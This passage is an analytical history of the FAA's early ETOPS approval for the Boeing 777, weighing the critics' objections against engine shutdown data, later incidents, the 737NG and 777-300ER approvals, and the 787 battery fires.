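The objections began well before the FAA published its conditions. In April 1991 Bob Reich, a United first officer, called early ETOPS "a pure marketing ploy". He sat on the committee that followed the issue for the Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union. Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who chaired the Airline Passengers Association of North America, said that "no amount of testing" could replace daily use. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked whether people wanted to take a brand-new aircraft to the edge of its limits or fly it comfortably within them until the bugs were out.

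Livingston was right if he meant that tests could not measure the shutdown rate as well as service could, or find every problem that arises at an airline. But planes in daily use carry passengers too. Wagner's question is closer to the actual choice, which was how far from an airport those passengers should be while the remaining faults were being found.

Sixteen days after the newspaper published his criticism, Reich wrote to it in different terms. He said that Boeing was attempting something very difficult and might not succeed, but that with early ETOPS as the goal, certification would be more thorough and the 777 would be "a far better product for the effort". The two statements are compatible, because a pilot can believe that extra testing will improve an aircraft and still doubt that the improvement will be enough to replace two years of service.

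In the summer of 1993 the union wrote to the FAA that it was "skeptical" that Boeing's tests could replace passenger service, which it called "the cornerstone to proving reliability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Flying Leap*. Leo Janssens, president of the Aviation Safety Institute, a safety advocacy group, wanted the FAA to keep requiring a period of airline use before allowing long flights.

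Airbus took the same position, but had more to gain from it. Each month the 777 had to wait would have helped Airbus sell the A340. Paul Clark, a marketing manager at Airbus, said the company still wanted to see "a certain amount of service experience" for new aircraft. An Airbus report warned that Boeing's marketing masterstroke could turn into a "Pandora's box", and that airlines would find any problems the tests missed.

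Airbus's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its argument rather than dismiss it, and Boeing had at least as much at stake. The prediction was partly correct, since United found the cracked landing-gear springs and the frozen door mechanism in airline service, but neither was the kind of fault that brings an aircraft down in the ocean.

### What Boeing and the FAA answered

Boeing's fullest reply came in The Seattle Times in August 1993 from Lars Andersen, who was responsible for ETOPS on the 777, and Chester Ekstrand, who directed flight training. They wrote that no twin-engine airliner had ever had an accident because one engine was shut down and the other then failed. They added that on more than 312,000 flights by the 767, only 15 aircraft had shut down an engine during the ETOPS part of the trip, and all had landed safely.

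That is about one shutdown in 21,000 flights, an excellent record, but the aircraft had qualified by the old route, after years of service. The record is good evidence that twins can cross oceans safely. The critics doubted that a twin could do so without those years of service, and the record is very weak evidence that it can.

Andersen and Ekstrand's better argument was that Boeing could build about 350 ETOPS features into the 777 from the start, whereas it had modified the 767 for ETOPS only after that aircraft entered service. Boeing also planned more than 70 new tests for the engines and more than 140 for other systems. Andersen and Ekstrand stressed that the FAA had promised nothing, and mentioned that a senior FAA official reportedly doubted that Boeing would meet all its objectives.

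Two of the seven parties that commented on the FAA's draft opposed 180-minute approval without any service experience, so the FAA had to respond publicly. It replied that its five requirements together made up for the missing experience. One of the two had suggested, as a compromise, that the 777 start at 120 minutes and move to 180 after a fixed number of engine-hours. The FAA agreed with this commenter that a 777 that fell short in its tests should get a lower limit. It did not explain why one that passed should start at 180 minutes, when a few months at 120 would have provided evidence from actual service.

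Some critics were satisfied by the time the FAA decided. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* reported in June 1995 that the International Airline Passengers Association considered its concerns met, though some pilots and passenger groups still objected. The pilots' union was satisfied later. When the FAA consulted on extending the 180-minute limit to 207 minutes, the union said that the existing ETOPS requirements had an excellent safety record (FAA, 2000). The union was judging by a service record, so its later view does not show that it had been wrong to ask for one.

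### Who had checked the tests

Three days before the first commercial flight, the Seattle Times' *Is The Faa Up To The Job?* (1995), an investigation of the agency, raised a different kind of objection. It found that Boeing employees had done the overwhelming majority of the certification work on the 777. When asked who should run the test programme, an FAA executive in Seattle replied, "It is their program." Boeing had changed some of the planned tests and never carried out others, and the FAA had not reviewed most of them. Boeing kept most of the data, which inspectors had to request, and the FAA accepted Boeing's refusal to publish even a full list of the tests.

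The newspaper also reported that David Hinson, the head of the FAA, had joined a delegation to Saudi Arabia in 1993 to help sell American aircraft, including the 777. His agency was then consulting on the conditions the 777 would have to meet. Hinson saw no conflict. Tom McSweeney, who ran the FAA's certification service, said he would hear about it "in a heartbeat" if the agency made Boeing miss a delivery date.

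The investigation covered certification in general and did not examine the Reliability Assessment Board. FAA officials rejected its description of the agency, and the newspaper itself acknowledged that flying was extremely safe. But the criticism applies especially strongly to early ETOPS. Under the old system, the main evidence was the number of engine shutdowns on airline flights. A manufacturer could dispute their causes, but it could not choose how many there were. Under the new system, Boeing and the engine makers ran the tests, inspected the engines and wrote the reports. The companies decided, for instance, which marks on a worn engine were only "minor deviations".

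Two decisions suggest that the FAA did not simply do what Boeing wanted. In 1994 Boeing asked to certify new versions of the 737 for early ETOPS without all of the 777's flight tests, and the FAA refused because the 777 had not yet proved the method. The FAA also held back the 777s with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines for months. The more plausible worry is that the agency could refuse a request but had too few people to notice what was missing from a report.

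### Europe's two-hour limit

The Joint Aviation Authorities, which coordinated certification for European countries, drew up requirements almost identical to the FAA's but were more cautious. An aircraft that met them would start at 120 minutes and move to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if it used General Electric's newer design. According to Air & Space's *Old Faithful*, the European restriction lasted a year. A fleet of six or seven aircraft, used as heavily as United's, would take about a year to accumulate 50,000 engine-hours.

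The lower limit made each flight only slightly safer, since cutting it from three hours to two reduces the risk by only a third under the double-failure formula. The waiting period was more useful because it would have exposed a very unreliable engine. An engine with five times the shutdown rate allowed by the 180-minute standard would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in 20,000 engine-hours, and a 99 per cent chance in 50,000. In the 777's test flying, the chance was at most about 45 per cent.

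Meeting these thresholds would not have proved that an engine met the standard. Even an engine that meets it has a 33 per cent chance of a shutdown in 20,000 hours, so regulators would still have had to investigate the cause of each shutdown, as the FAA did. But the thresholds would have given regulators much more information after a short delay. Ten aircraft flying as much as United's would reach 20,000 engine-hours in just over three months and 50,000 in about eight.

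It is less clear how much the delay would have cost. Andersen and Ekstrand wrote that only one busy route in the world, between the US mainland and Hawaii, required 180 minutes, although the longer limit allowed more direct flights elsewhere. They were arguing that Europe's decision would not hurt sales, but their point also weakens Boeing's case for needing 180 minutes on the first day. But Bill Whitlow, a financial analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor that the fastest growth was across the Pacific and that ETOPS approval opened that market.

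Norris reported in May 1995 that the European authorities' ETOPS committee would not meet again until October. United could still begin its London service because the FAA's approval let American airlines fly to and from Europe.

### United's own limit

United, which had helped to test the 777, did not at first fly it as far from an airport as the FAA allowed. According to DeSantis, the airline stayed within 120 minutes, the limit that Europe had chosen, for the first few months to appease pilots in the union.

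This probably had little effect on United at first. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that flights between the United States and Europe can pass near Labrador or Iceland without going three hours from an airport. The limit also does not show that United doubted the aircraft. McKinzie, United's programme manager, said in May that the test crews had "virtually flown the wings off it".

The FAA's approval set a maximum, so an airline could fly below it without contradicting the agency. But United was the only airline flying the 777 that summer, and because it stayed below the maximum, nobody was yet relying on the FAA's most contested judgement, that the aircraft was ready from its first day in service to fly between two and three hours from a diversion airport. Those months without a shutdown therefore provide evidence about the engines but don't show how the aircraft would perform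 on 180-minute routes.

They also supplied a little of the service record that the FAA had decided not to require. If United averaged four aircraft over three months, each flying at a rate of 3,800 hours a year, their engines ran for about 7,600 hours. That is more than in the test flights, though well below Europe's lower threshold. An engine type with five times the standard's shutdown rate would have had a slightly better than even chance of at least one shutdown in that time.

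## How the 777's engines performed in service

None of the three engine types shut down in flight during its first year with an airline. The Pratt & Whitney engines achieved this even though more than 40 per cent of their aircraft's passenger flights that year took place under ETOPS conditions, according to Norris and Kingsley-Jones. Shutdowns did occur later, and in its 2003 review in the Federal Register, the FAA gave the highest twelve-month shutdown rate for each type and listed 24 engine problems from the early years.

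| Engine | Entered service | First shutdown listed | Peak rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Problems listed | Shutdowns among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | June 1995 | August 1996 | 0.018 (October 1996) | 7 | 2 |
| General Electric GE90 | November 1995 | November 1997 | 0.021 (July 1998) | 8 | 5 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent 800 | Spring 1996 | May 1997 | 0.016 (December 1997) | 9 | 2 |

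All three peak rates were close to 0.02, the limit for 180-minute ETOPS approval. General Electric's rate exceeded that limit for one month, although the FAA wrote that the rates had stayed within it.

These rates are based on very few shutdowns. Pratt & Whitney had two in the year to October 1996, so a rate of 0.018 implies about 111,000 engine-hours. A third would have pushed the rate over the limit, to 0.027. General Electric had four in the year to July 1998, in about 190,000 engine-hours, and one fewer would have brought its rate under the limit, to 0.016. Pratt & Whitney's two shutdowns are statistically compatible with any true rate from about 0.002 to 0.065.

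The FAA's list may also be incomplete. Rolls-Royce's rate peaked in December 1997, but its last listed shutdown was in September. A growing fleet's twelve-month rate declines until the next shutdown, so the December peak suggests an unlisted shutdown after September.

The GE90's early run without a shutdown was still informative. According to GE Aircraft Engines' *GE90 Demonstrates Reliable Performance in First 20 Months of Revenue Service* (1997), 777s with GE90 engines had flown more than 30,000 hours without a shutdown by June 1997. That is 60,000 engine-hours, ten times the generous estimate for the Pratt & Whitney version's test flying. An engine that just met the standard would have had about a 30 per cent chance of such a run, and an engine with five times the permitted shutdown rate about a 1 in 400 chance. But all five of the GE90 shutdowns on the FAA's list came in the next seventeen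 months.

### The 24 problems

The FAA described each problem in a line or two. Sorting those descriptions by cause gives roughly this result:

| Cause | Problems | Shutdowns among them |
|---|---|---|
| A part cracked, stuck or broke | 11 | 3 |
| A mistake in assembly or maintenance | 6 | 4 |
| An object damaged the engine | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear from the description | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 9 |

The broken parts include two cracked housings around Rolls-Royce drive shafts, two failed bearings in General Electric engines, and a valve in a GE90's fuel control. The valve stuck during an approach, and the crew could not restart the engine. Tests have a fair chance of exposing faults like these, and the FAA found that a closer look at the test engines would have exposed most of the early ones.

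Four of the six mistakes by people led to an engine shutdown, compared with three of the eleven broken parts. With so few cases, the difference may be chance, or harmless mistakes may seldom have reached the FAA's list. But a difference also makes physical sense, because a crack often grows slowly enough for someone to notice it, while a badly fitted oil pipe can drain an engine's oil on its next flight.

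Both Pratt & Whitney shutdowns came from work meant to improve the engine. In October 1995 a 777 diverted after the oil reading in one engine fell to zero, which the FAA connected with a problem in a particular oil line. Pratt & Whitney then upgraded that line across the fleet, but someone left the plastic shipping cap in one engine during the upgrade, and the crew shut it down in August 1996. Six weeks later another crew shut down an engine because of a loose oil line, which the FAA called a repeat of the shipping-cap problem. At about that time Pratt & Whitney told Norris and Kingsley-Jones that it had "largely" overcome its trouble with cracking oil lines. In July 1997 a 777 with Rolls-Royce engines also had to divert, because a mechanic replacing a drive shaft had fitted a seal incorrectly. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a repair can introduce a new fault. These faults came from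 mistakes made during the repairs, which no analysis of the improved part would have predicted.

Oil was involved in 15 of the 24 problems. An engine on one Pratt & Whitney-powered aircraft lost 12 quarts of oil in about three hours of training flights, which is roughly as long as the longest permitted diversion.

### Whether the process had failed

For two years after each approval, the FAA worried that these discoveries meant early ETOPS had failed at its main task of finding such faults before passengers flew. The low shutdown rates did not resolve this concern, because some of the faults could easily have stopped an engine but did not. For example, the crew of a 777 with Rolls-Royce engines saw an oil-pressure warning only after landing. The shaft driving the oil pump had broken. If it had broken an hour or two earlier, the crew would probably have lost the engine in flight.

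The FAA noted that the shutdown rates would have been significantly higher if every event on its list had ended in a shutdown. It gave no figures, but the engine-hours above allow an estimate. Pratt & Whitney's five listed events in the year to October 1996 would have made its rate 0.045, and General Electric's six in the year to July 1998 would have made its rate about 0.03. Both rates exceed the 180-minute standard but meet the 0.05 limit for 120 minutes, the approval level at which European regulators had wanted the 777 to start.

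The FAA concluded that the actual rates "prove" that it, Boeing, the engine makers and other regulators had managed the problems successfully. "Prove" is too strong, because the broken pump shaft did not cause a shutdown only thanks to the timing of the break, which nobody controlled. But much of the success did come from deliberate effort. Pratt & Whitney stationed response teams at every major airport used by 777s with its engines, and Boeing's reports reached the FAA while the fleet was still small. The FAA described problem reporting as the "catch-all" for design flaws that the other four requirements had missed. By that account, the 777 was not fully mature when it entered service, and engineers were still fixing design flaws while it carried passengers.

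### British Airways and the gearbox bearings

British Airways first used its 777s mainly on routes to the Gulf because the General Electric version did not yet have ETOPS approval. In January 1996 it temporarily grounded two of its first three aircraft after seals in the thrust-reverser ducts tore. FlightGlobal reported that flights to Boston began on 27 October 1996. In February 1997 the airline introduced the 777-200IGW, a heavier, longer-range version with a more powerful GE90.

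On 21 February 1997 a routine inspection found metal in the chip detectors of two engines, according to FlightGlobal's *BA suspends 777IGW ETOPS operations*. Chip detectors are magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the oil, and these particles are often an early sign that a bearing or gear is breaking up. Three days later a 777-200IGW on its way to Boston turned back to London. The FAA's entry for that date describes the loss of a backup generator, then an oil-filter warning, and gives the cause as a failed bearing where the gearbox drives the generator. British Airways suspended ETOPS flights by all three of its 777-200IGWs, which took them off transatlantic routes.

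While General Electric worked on new bearings, the three aircraft were to fly for about a month with the gearbox and generator arrangement of the ordinary 777-200, according to Aviation Week's *GE Working On New GE90 Gearbox Bearings For 777IGW*. The fault therefore seems to have been in something that had changed since the first version. The more powerful engine had needed only smaller tests of its changes, and these apparently missed a weakness that appeared within weeks of entry into service.

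None of this affected the shutdown rate, because no engine had shut down. In June 1997 GE Aircraft Engines announced that the GE90 had flown twenty months without a shutdown and that engine trouble had delayed or cancelled only 0.03 per cent of flights. Both figures covered the 777-200IGW, but GE did not mention the gearbox. These two standard measures of engine reliability barely reflected an airline's decision to take its newest aircraft off ocean routes.

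The response was a good example of the "preclude" principle. Mechanics found the metal before an engine failed, and the airline moved the aircraft to routes closer to airports. However, two of the six engines on those aircraft had shed metal at about the same time, as one would expect from a shared design fault.

### Backup generators as a shared cause

Boeing had added a backup generator to each engine to make diversions safer, but a failed generator could shut down the engine. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 777-200 and -300 Series Airplanes* (1999) describes two recent shutdowns of Rolls-Royce engines. In both, a backup generator failed and its shaft sheared, then debris from the damaged drive bearing contaminated the gearbox, and the engine's oil pump failed.

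Until then, airlines could fly a 777 for up to ten days with a sheared generator shaft. That rule makes sense if the generator is only a spare source of electricity, but much less if a broken one can also stop the engine.

The FAA was still investigating the cause but suspected that mechanics were servicing the generators' oil incorrectly. It pointed out that if the same person made that mistake on both engines before the same flight, both engines could shut down. The order covered all three engine types because they used the same generators. It banned flights with a sheared shaft and required a check before every flight. One person could no longer service or replace both generators before the same flight. If an airline replaced both, the aircraft had to fly at least an hour on a non-ETOPS flight before it could return to ocean routes. The FAA considered the matter urgent enough to issue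 the order without first asking for public comment.

The tests had not revealed this way a double failure could happen, and a normal waiting period might not have either. Pratt & Whitney's 777 engines alone were running more than 100,000 hours a year by late 1996, so they must have passed 250,000 hours well before 1999. The generator also shows that the two aims of ETOPS can conflict, because Boeing added it to make diversions safer and it became a new cause of them.

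### Three hours on one engine

On 17 March 2003, United flight 842 was crossing the Pacific from Auckland to Los Angeles when the crew received a warning that one of the 777's Pratt & Whitney engines was low on oil, and then another that the oil was too hot. According to DeSantis, they throttled the engine back to idle and, when the temperature kept rising, shut it down. A bearing in the engine had failed. The nearest airport, Honolulu, was three hours away. After checking the weather there, the crew chose Kona, also in Hawaii, and landed safely after flying for 177 minutes on one engine against headwinds.

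The flight came within three minutes of the 180-minute limit. Regulators measure that limit in still air, so a stronger headwind could have made the diversion longer than three hours without breaking the rules. This is partly why fuel reserves and the crew's choice of airport matter as much as the approved time limit.

The safe landing is almost no evidence of how reliable the other engine was, because almost any certified jet engine would have lasted the 177 minutes to Kona. An engine that only just met the 180-minute standard would have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing in that time, and one five times worse would have had a chance of about 1 in 3,400.

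The United diversion is much better evidence on protection. The remaining engine had to keep a very large aircraft flying while its generators ran the essential systems, and the crew had to manage the failure, the weather and the fuel for three hours. Boeing had demonstrated most of this on its eight single-engine test flights, although those crews knew the diversion was coming, while the United crew had no warning and was carrying passengers. Those flights tested capability rather than reliability, and in this case their results predicted performance in service well.

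### Much lower shutdown rates

The rates fell after the peaks of 1996 to 1998. GE (2005) gave a shutdown rate of 0.003 per 1,000 engine-hours for the GE90-94B, a later version of the original engine. That is less than a sixth of the 180-minute limit, or one shutdown in about 21,000 eight-hour flights. GE Aerospace later announced a rate of 0.0014 for the same engine, but counted only shutdowns that the engine itself had caused. Shutdowns with other causes presumably also matter to passengers over the ocean.

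The GE90-115B, which powers the 777-300ER, made a better start than any of the 777's first three engines. It entered service in 2004, after testing under the FAA's amended conditions. By November 2005 it had run for more than 160,000 hours and 22,000 cycles without a shutdown, and no airline had needed to remove one from an aircraft. Demonstrating the 180-minute standard statistically takes about 150,000 hours without a shutdown. The GE90-115B passed that mark in about a year and a half of service, which no affordable test programme could have done beforehand.

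That is encouraging for the revised method, but the new teardown rule does not deserve all the credit. By then, General Electric also had almost a decade of experience with the GE90, including the problems with bearings, valves and oil-filter bolts in the 1990s.

### Ice in the fuel

On 17 January 2008 British Airways flight 38, a 777 with Rolls-Royce engines, was about to land at Heathrow after flying from Beijing when both engines lost thrust. The plane came down short of the runway. Forty-seven of the 152 people aboard were injured, but nobody died.

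The cause was ice. Jet fuel contains traces of water, and some of that water had frozen inside the fuel pipes during the long, cold flight. When the engines needed more fuel during the approach, the ice broke loose and clogged the heat exchangers, which use hot engine oil to warm the fuel. British investigators concluded that the certification rules had not covered this kind of blockage because nobody had recognised the risk. Both engines had the same type of heat exchanger and received the same cold fuel, so having two engines gave little protection.

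The blockage needed an unusual combination of low temperatures, hours of low fuel flow and then a sudden demand for more fuel. Most of the original test flights were too short to keep the fuel cold for long, but airlines had been making long, cold flights with the same engines for almost twelve years. Another hundred long test flights would probably have missed the problem, as thousands of airline flights had. A regulator who insisted on 250,000 engine-hours would still have approved the aircraft in the 1990s with the same weakness.

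DeSantis does not count the accident against ETOPS. He argues that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, and that flight 38 crashed during landing, outside the ETOPS part of a flight. He is right about where the aircraft was, but the ice had built up in cruise, and the 60-minute rule existed to guard against losing both engines at once. If the ice had come loose over the ocean, the crew might or might not have had time to restore the fuel flow. The accident shows that an aircraft can have a long record without a double engine failure and still have a fault that could cause one. Later approval would not have prevented the crash, so it does not show that early approval was a mistake.

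### Old fan blades and new gearboxes

In February 2018 a fan blade broke in the right engine of United flight 1175, a 777 carrying 378 people from San Francisco to Honolulu. The blade broke over the Pacific, shortly before the descent, and the aircraft landed safely. Blades also broke on a Japan Airlines 777 in December 2020 and on another United 777 near Denver in February 2021. All three aircraft had Pratt & Whitney engines. According to Business Travel News' *Boeing 777s grounded* (2021), after the third failure Boeing advised the five American and Asian airlines flying 777s with that series of engine to ground those aircraft, which were some of the oldest 777s in service.

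Metal fatigue had cracked the blades over many years of flying. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* lists an average of about 700 flights a year for each 777. At that rate, an aircraft from 1995 would have made about 16,000 flights by 2018, more than five times the number simulated in the 3,000-cycle test. Boeing puts the most-used 777 at about 43,000 flights. Neither the test engines that ran ahead of the young fleet nor the traditional waiting period could have shown how a blade would behave after two decades.

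Engines have to be protected against ageing by inspection, and inspection failed in the case of flight 1175. US investigators found that an inspector had seen a sign of the crack at an earlier overhaul and had attributed it to the paint. Engineers had similarly misjudged the "minor deviations" in the original test engines.

New parts can cause trouble in an old design too. In 2013, nine years after the GE90-115B entered service, two 777-300ERs had engine failures in flight. General Electric traced the problem to about 118 gearboxes made between September and March, International Business Times reported. About 25 of the affected aircraft were in service and another 44 were still in production. A 2022 FAA directive again concerned two GE90 shutdowns caused by failed gears in that gearbox. The engine's good record up to 2012 was based on gearboxes made before then, so it could not show whether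 a later batch would be reliable.

### The latest figures

The most recent figures come from the manufacturers. In *Nine for GE90!*, a GE Aerospace article for the engine's thirtieth anniversary, Noon (2025) reports that the GE90 has a dispatch reliability of 99.98 per cent and has completed about 22 million flights and more than 100 million flight hours. Boeing reports that more than 1,300 777s are in operation and that the type had made 15.9 million commercial flights by December 2023.

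Dispatch reliability is the share of flights that leave without an engine-related cancellation or delay of at least fifteen minutes. Noon does not give a shutdown rate, and dispatch reliability is a poor substitute for one. The GE90's dispatch reliability was 99.97 per cent in June 1997 and almost the same in 2025, although in between its shutdown rate rose above the limit for 180-minute ETOPS and then fell to a small fraction of it.

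The totals allow a rough check on the calculation behind ETOPS. Noon's figures imply an average flight of about four and a half hours. If that holds for every 777, the fleet had flown about 70 million hours by the end of 2023. For engines with GE's 2005 rate of 0.003, the formula predicts that unrelated failures would stop both engines during a three-hour diversion about once in 18.5 billion flight hours. If British Airways 38 is the only 777 flight to have lost thrust in both engines because of a technical fault, the observed rate is one in 70 million. A single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 13 million to one in nearly 3 billion. Even the lowest rate in that range is about six times what the formula predicts for unrelated failures.

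## Later airliners approved by similar methods

The 777's first engines did well in service, but one programme is not enough to tell how much of that came from the method and how much from luck. Boeing put several later twin-engine airliners through most of the same steps, with mixed results. Within six months of a new version of the 737 entering service, its engines were shutting down too often to meet even the 120-minute standard. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery failures nine days apart.

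### A 737 without the 1,000 flights

The 737 Next Generation, Boeing's redesigned family of short-haul twins, entered service in December 1997, starting with the 737-700. The FAA had refused to write early ETOPS conditions for it without the full set of flight tests, but Boeing went ahead with the rest of the programme. Its engineers reviewed past problems, set up a reporting system like the 777's, and ran a deliberately unbalanced engine through 3,000 cycles and three simulated 180-minute diversions. In place of the 1,000 flights, Boeing made 61 flights under ETOPS conditions, including three 180-minute diversions on one engine. Southwest Airlines crews and mechanics also took part in a 50-flight demonstration.

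Boeing asked for 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours in service instead of 250,000. According to its 2003 review in the Federal Register, the FAA agreed because it thought those hours and the three diversions more than made up for the missing flights. It also gave Boeing credit for the exceptional reliability of the older 737s and for its handling of the 777's early faults.

The early results were good. The tests exposed no significant design problem in the engines. Two engines did shut down during test flights, but one had a false indication that a software change cured, and the other shutdown came from an inappropriate test condition. After 45 days in service, the aircraft had a dispatch reliability of 98.96 per cent, better than any earlier Boeing. Then the shutdowns began. (The engine-hours for June in this table follow from the published rate.)

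| Date in 1998 | Fleet engine-hours | Shutdowns so far | Rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 May | about 30,000 | 1 | about 0.03 |
| End of June | about 59,000 | 5 | 0.085 |
| Around the end of the year | over 300,000 | 6 | 0.020 |

The FAA was still assessing the aircraft when an engine shut down for the first time, and it delayed its decision until Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, had the causes under control. It granted 120-minute ETOPS approval about a year after the aircraft entered service. By then the fleet had flown more than the 250,000 engine-hours that Boeing had hoped not to need before approval.

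The FAA could have learned very little from the first 15,000 hours. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the 120-minute limit, has about a 47 per cent chance (e^(−0.05 × 15)) of completing them without a shutdown. Even at 0.085, the worst rate the fleet reached, the chance is 28 per cent. The fleet would have needed about 60,000 hours without a shutdown to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.05.

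Chance alone probably does not explain the cluster that followed. Six shutdowns in 300,000 hours is a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. If the engines had failed steadily at that rate, the chance of four more shutdowns in the 29,000 hours after the first would have been about 1 in 300. The six shutdowns had three root causes, all of them design problems, and they stopped once engineers dealt with those causes. The FAA had expected its tests to catch this sort of engine, one with a few specific flaws rather than many small weaknesses.

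This is more troubling because the flaws appeared after fewer cycles than the test engine had already completed on the ground. Boeing expected the most-used engines to have a little over 2,000 cycles when the fleet reached 15,000 hours. According to GE Aerospace's *CFM56-7-Powered Boeing 737 Receives 180-Minute ETOPS Approval* (1999), Southwest's aircraft averaged 13 flights a day, so even the busiest engines would have had only about 3,000 cycles by the end of June. Perhaps the test engine happened not to have the weak parts, or the flaws needed conditions that a test stand cannot reproduce. Engineers may also have overlooked early signs of damage, as they did on the 777, but the FAA did not say whether a closer inspection would have helped.

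The engine itself proved reliable. By September 1999, when the FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes, the fleet's engines had flown more than 1.4 million hours and their shutdown rate had fallen to 0.008.

### What the FAA inferred from the 737

The FAA chose to study the 737 because its approval programme closely resembled the one Boeing was proposing for the 777-300ER. The 737 was therefore the nearest precedent for dropping the 1,000 flights, but it had been approved without them and had developed faults. The FAA still dropped the flights for the 777-300ER because it doubted that they would have exposed the 737's faults.

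The FAA also saw the 737 as confirmation that a lack of serious failures in testing is weak evidence of a good design. It could therefore use the requirement that test failures resemble those on approved aircraft to reject a bad aircraft, but had much weaker reason to trust an aircraft because it had passed.

The FAA therefore relied more on the problem reports that Boeing filed after approval. The agency argued that even if it had approved the 737 before the first shutdown, those reports would have revealed the causes in time for it to order changes or withdraw the approval.

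The numbers mostly support this argument. At a rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and with a two-hour diversion, unrelated failures would stop both engines about once in 35 million flight hours. That is almost three times the risk the FAA had accepted for 120-minute flights. But the fleet flew only about 14,000 hours between the first shutdown and the end of June. Even if it had spent all that time two hours from an airport, the chance of a double failure would have been about 1 in 2,400.

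But this argument supports being able to manage a bad engine, whereas the FAA had designed the special conditions to identify one before certification. Unlike the first 777 passengers, the 737's passengers were also protected by the FAA's insistence on some service experience, however little, so the aircraft was still flying close to airports when its engines began to shut down. This timing was partly luck, since an assessment completed a few weeks sooner would have led to approval before the first shutdown.

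The FAA concluded that it could not be certain an aircraft approved early would be as mature as one approved on its service record. But it held that the five requirements, along with its normal oversight, "adequately compensate for that uncertainty". The 737 is weak support for this view, because Boeing had not met all five requirements and the FAA had not granted the approval.

### The 777-300ER

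The 777-300ER was the first version that Boeing tested under the revised conditions, and Air France began flying it on 10 May 2004. A year later, four airlines had a total of 17, and GE (2005) reported that the planes' engines had run for more than 64,000 hours without a shutdown or an unscheduled removal.

An engine at the 180-minute standard of 0.02 would have had a 28 per cent chance of such a year. The chance would have been 4 per cent for an engine at 0.05, and less than half a per cent for one as bad as the 737's engine at its worst. The first year was therefore good evidence against a repeat of 1998, but the fleet needed several more months to show that the engine met the standard for the routes it was flying.

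After a similar number of engine-hours, the 737 had had five shutdowns. However, this comparison favours the 777-300ER, because its engines had made only 8,200 flights in total. At the average flight length that GE Aerospace's 1999 figures imply, the 737's engines would have made about 33,000 flights in 59,000 hours, with four times as many take-offs and climbs in which to fail.

The same difference made the ground test more useful for the 777, for which the FAA invented the early ETOPS method, than for the 737. The 777-300ER's engines averaged about 240 flights each in their first year, so a test engine with 3,000 cycles was years ahead of them. A 737 flying 13 times a day would catch up with its test engine in less than eight months. If a manufacturer finds a worn part in a test engine after 3,000 cycles, it has time to design a better one for a long-haul aircraft, but on a busy short-haul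 aircraft the same part may already be failing in service.

### Early ETOPS becomes a general rule

For the 777, the FAA had needed to write special conditions. Its general rule, which it explains in FAA (2007), made early ETOPS a standing option for any manufacturer. Appendix K to the Part 25 design rules gives a twin three ways to qualify:

| Method | Service before approval | Flight tests for ETOPS |
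|---|---|---|
| Service experience | Normally 250,000 engine-hours, with a low enough shutdown rate | A diversion on one engine with other serious failures |
| Early ETOPS (section K25.2.2) | None | A full programme of long flights and maximum-length diversions |
| Combined | At least 15,000 engine-hours | The same as for service experience |

The combined method also requires everything else in early ETOPS, including the 3,000-cycle engine test. It is essentially Boeing's earlier arrangement for the 737, with the same 15,000 hours. Those hours replace a flight programme that the FAA expected to last only a few hundred hours, and neither could establish a shutdown rate. The exchange is therefore fairer than it looks, although it seems odd after 1998 because the 737 had passed its 15,000 hours perfectly.

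The FAA kept the review of past problems, the teardown inspections, the problem reports and the comparison with approved aircraft. It also kept the new purpose of the flight tests and agreed with Boeing that they were "not an endurance test". The pilots' union wanted a much more thorough inspection of the aircraft after the tests, like those in an airline's heaviest maintenance checks. The FAA refused because so few hours and take-offs would cause little wear.

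One change partly met a request that the FAA had rejected in 1994. The appendix in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* now requires a manufacturer that relies on analysis to design the engines and their installation with the objective of a shutdown rate of 0.02 or less, or 0.01 for diversions beyond 180 minutes. The manufacturer does not have to demonstrate these design targets in tests.

The double-failure formula gives the same risk for a twelve-hour diversion at a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours as for a three-hour diversion at 0.02. Above 180 minutes, the FAA therefore stopped treating engine reliability as the limit on how far a twin could fly from an airport. Other equipment, such as the cargo fire suppression system, would set the limit.

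European regulators thought that writing the methods into the rule was too prescriptive. The FAA replied that it expected manufacturers other than Boeing and Airbus to apply, and wanted them to use methods that had already worked. But a newcomer would have trouble with the review of past problems, because it begins with the applicant's own earlier airliners and a newcomer would have few to learn from.

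The rule also requires manufacturers to test any technology that is new to them. Dassault, a French maker of business jets, complained that the FAA had not defined "new" and wanted to limit the tests to equipment that works only for a limited time, such as fire suppression, and to systems likely to fail more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The FAA answered that each company would know what was new to it, and that these tests stood in for service experience. Dassault's version had a serious weakness, because a manufacturer could have avoided testing an unfamiliar component by predicting that it would hardly ever fail.

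### The 787's batteries

Boeing made such a prediction for the batteries of the 787, its first entirely new airliner since the 777. It had designed the 787 for ETOPS from the start, and the aircraft entered service in September 2011 with 180-minute approval. To save fuel, Boeing powered more of the aircraft's systems electrically, which required larger batteries. According to DeSantis, nickel-cadmium batteries would have added about 200 pounds, so Boeing chose lithium-ion, which it had never used on a jet.

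On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787 landed in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. A cleaner noticed smoke after the passengers and crew had left the aircraft. The battery that starts the auxiliary power unit was on fire, and firefighters took an hour and forty minutes to control it. The aircraft was eighteen days old and had flown for 169 hours. On 16 January the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 overheated during a domestic flight in Japan. The crew diverted, and the passengers left by the emergency slides. Regulators around the world then grounded all fifty 787s in service.

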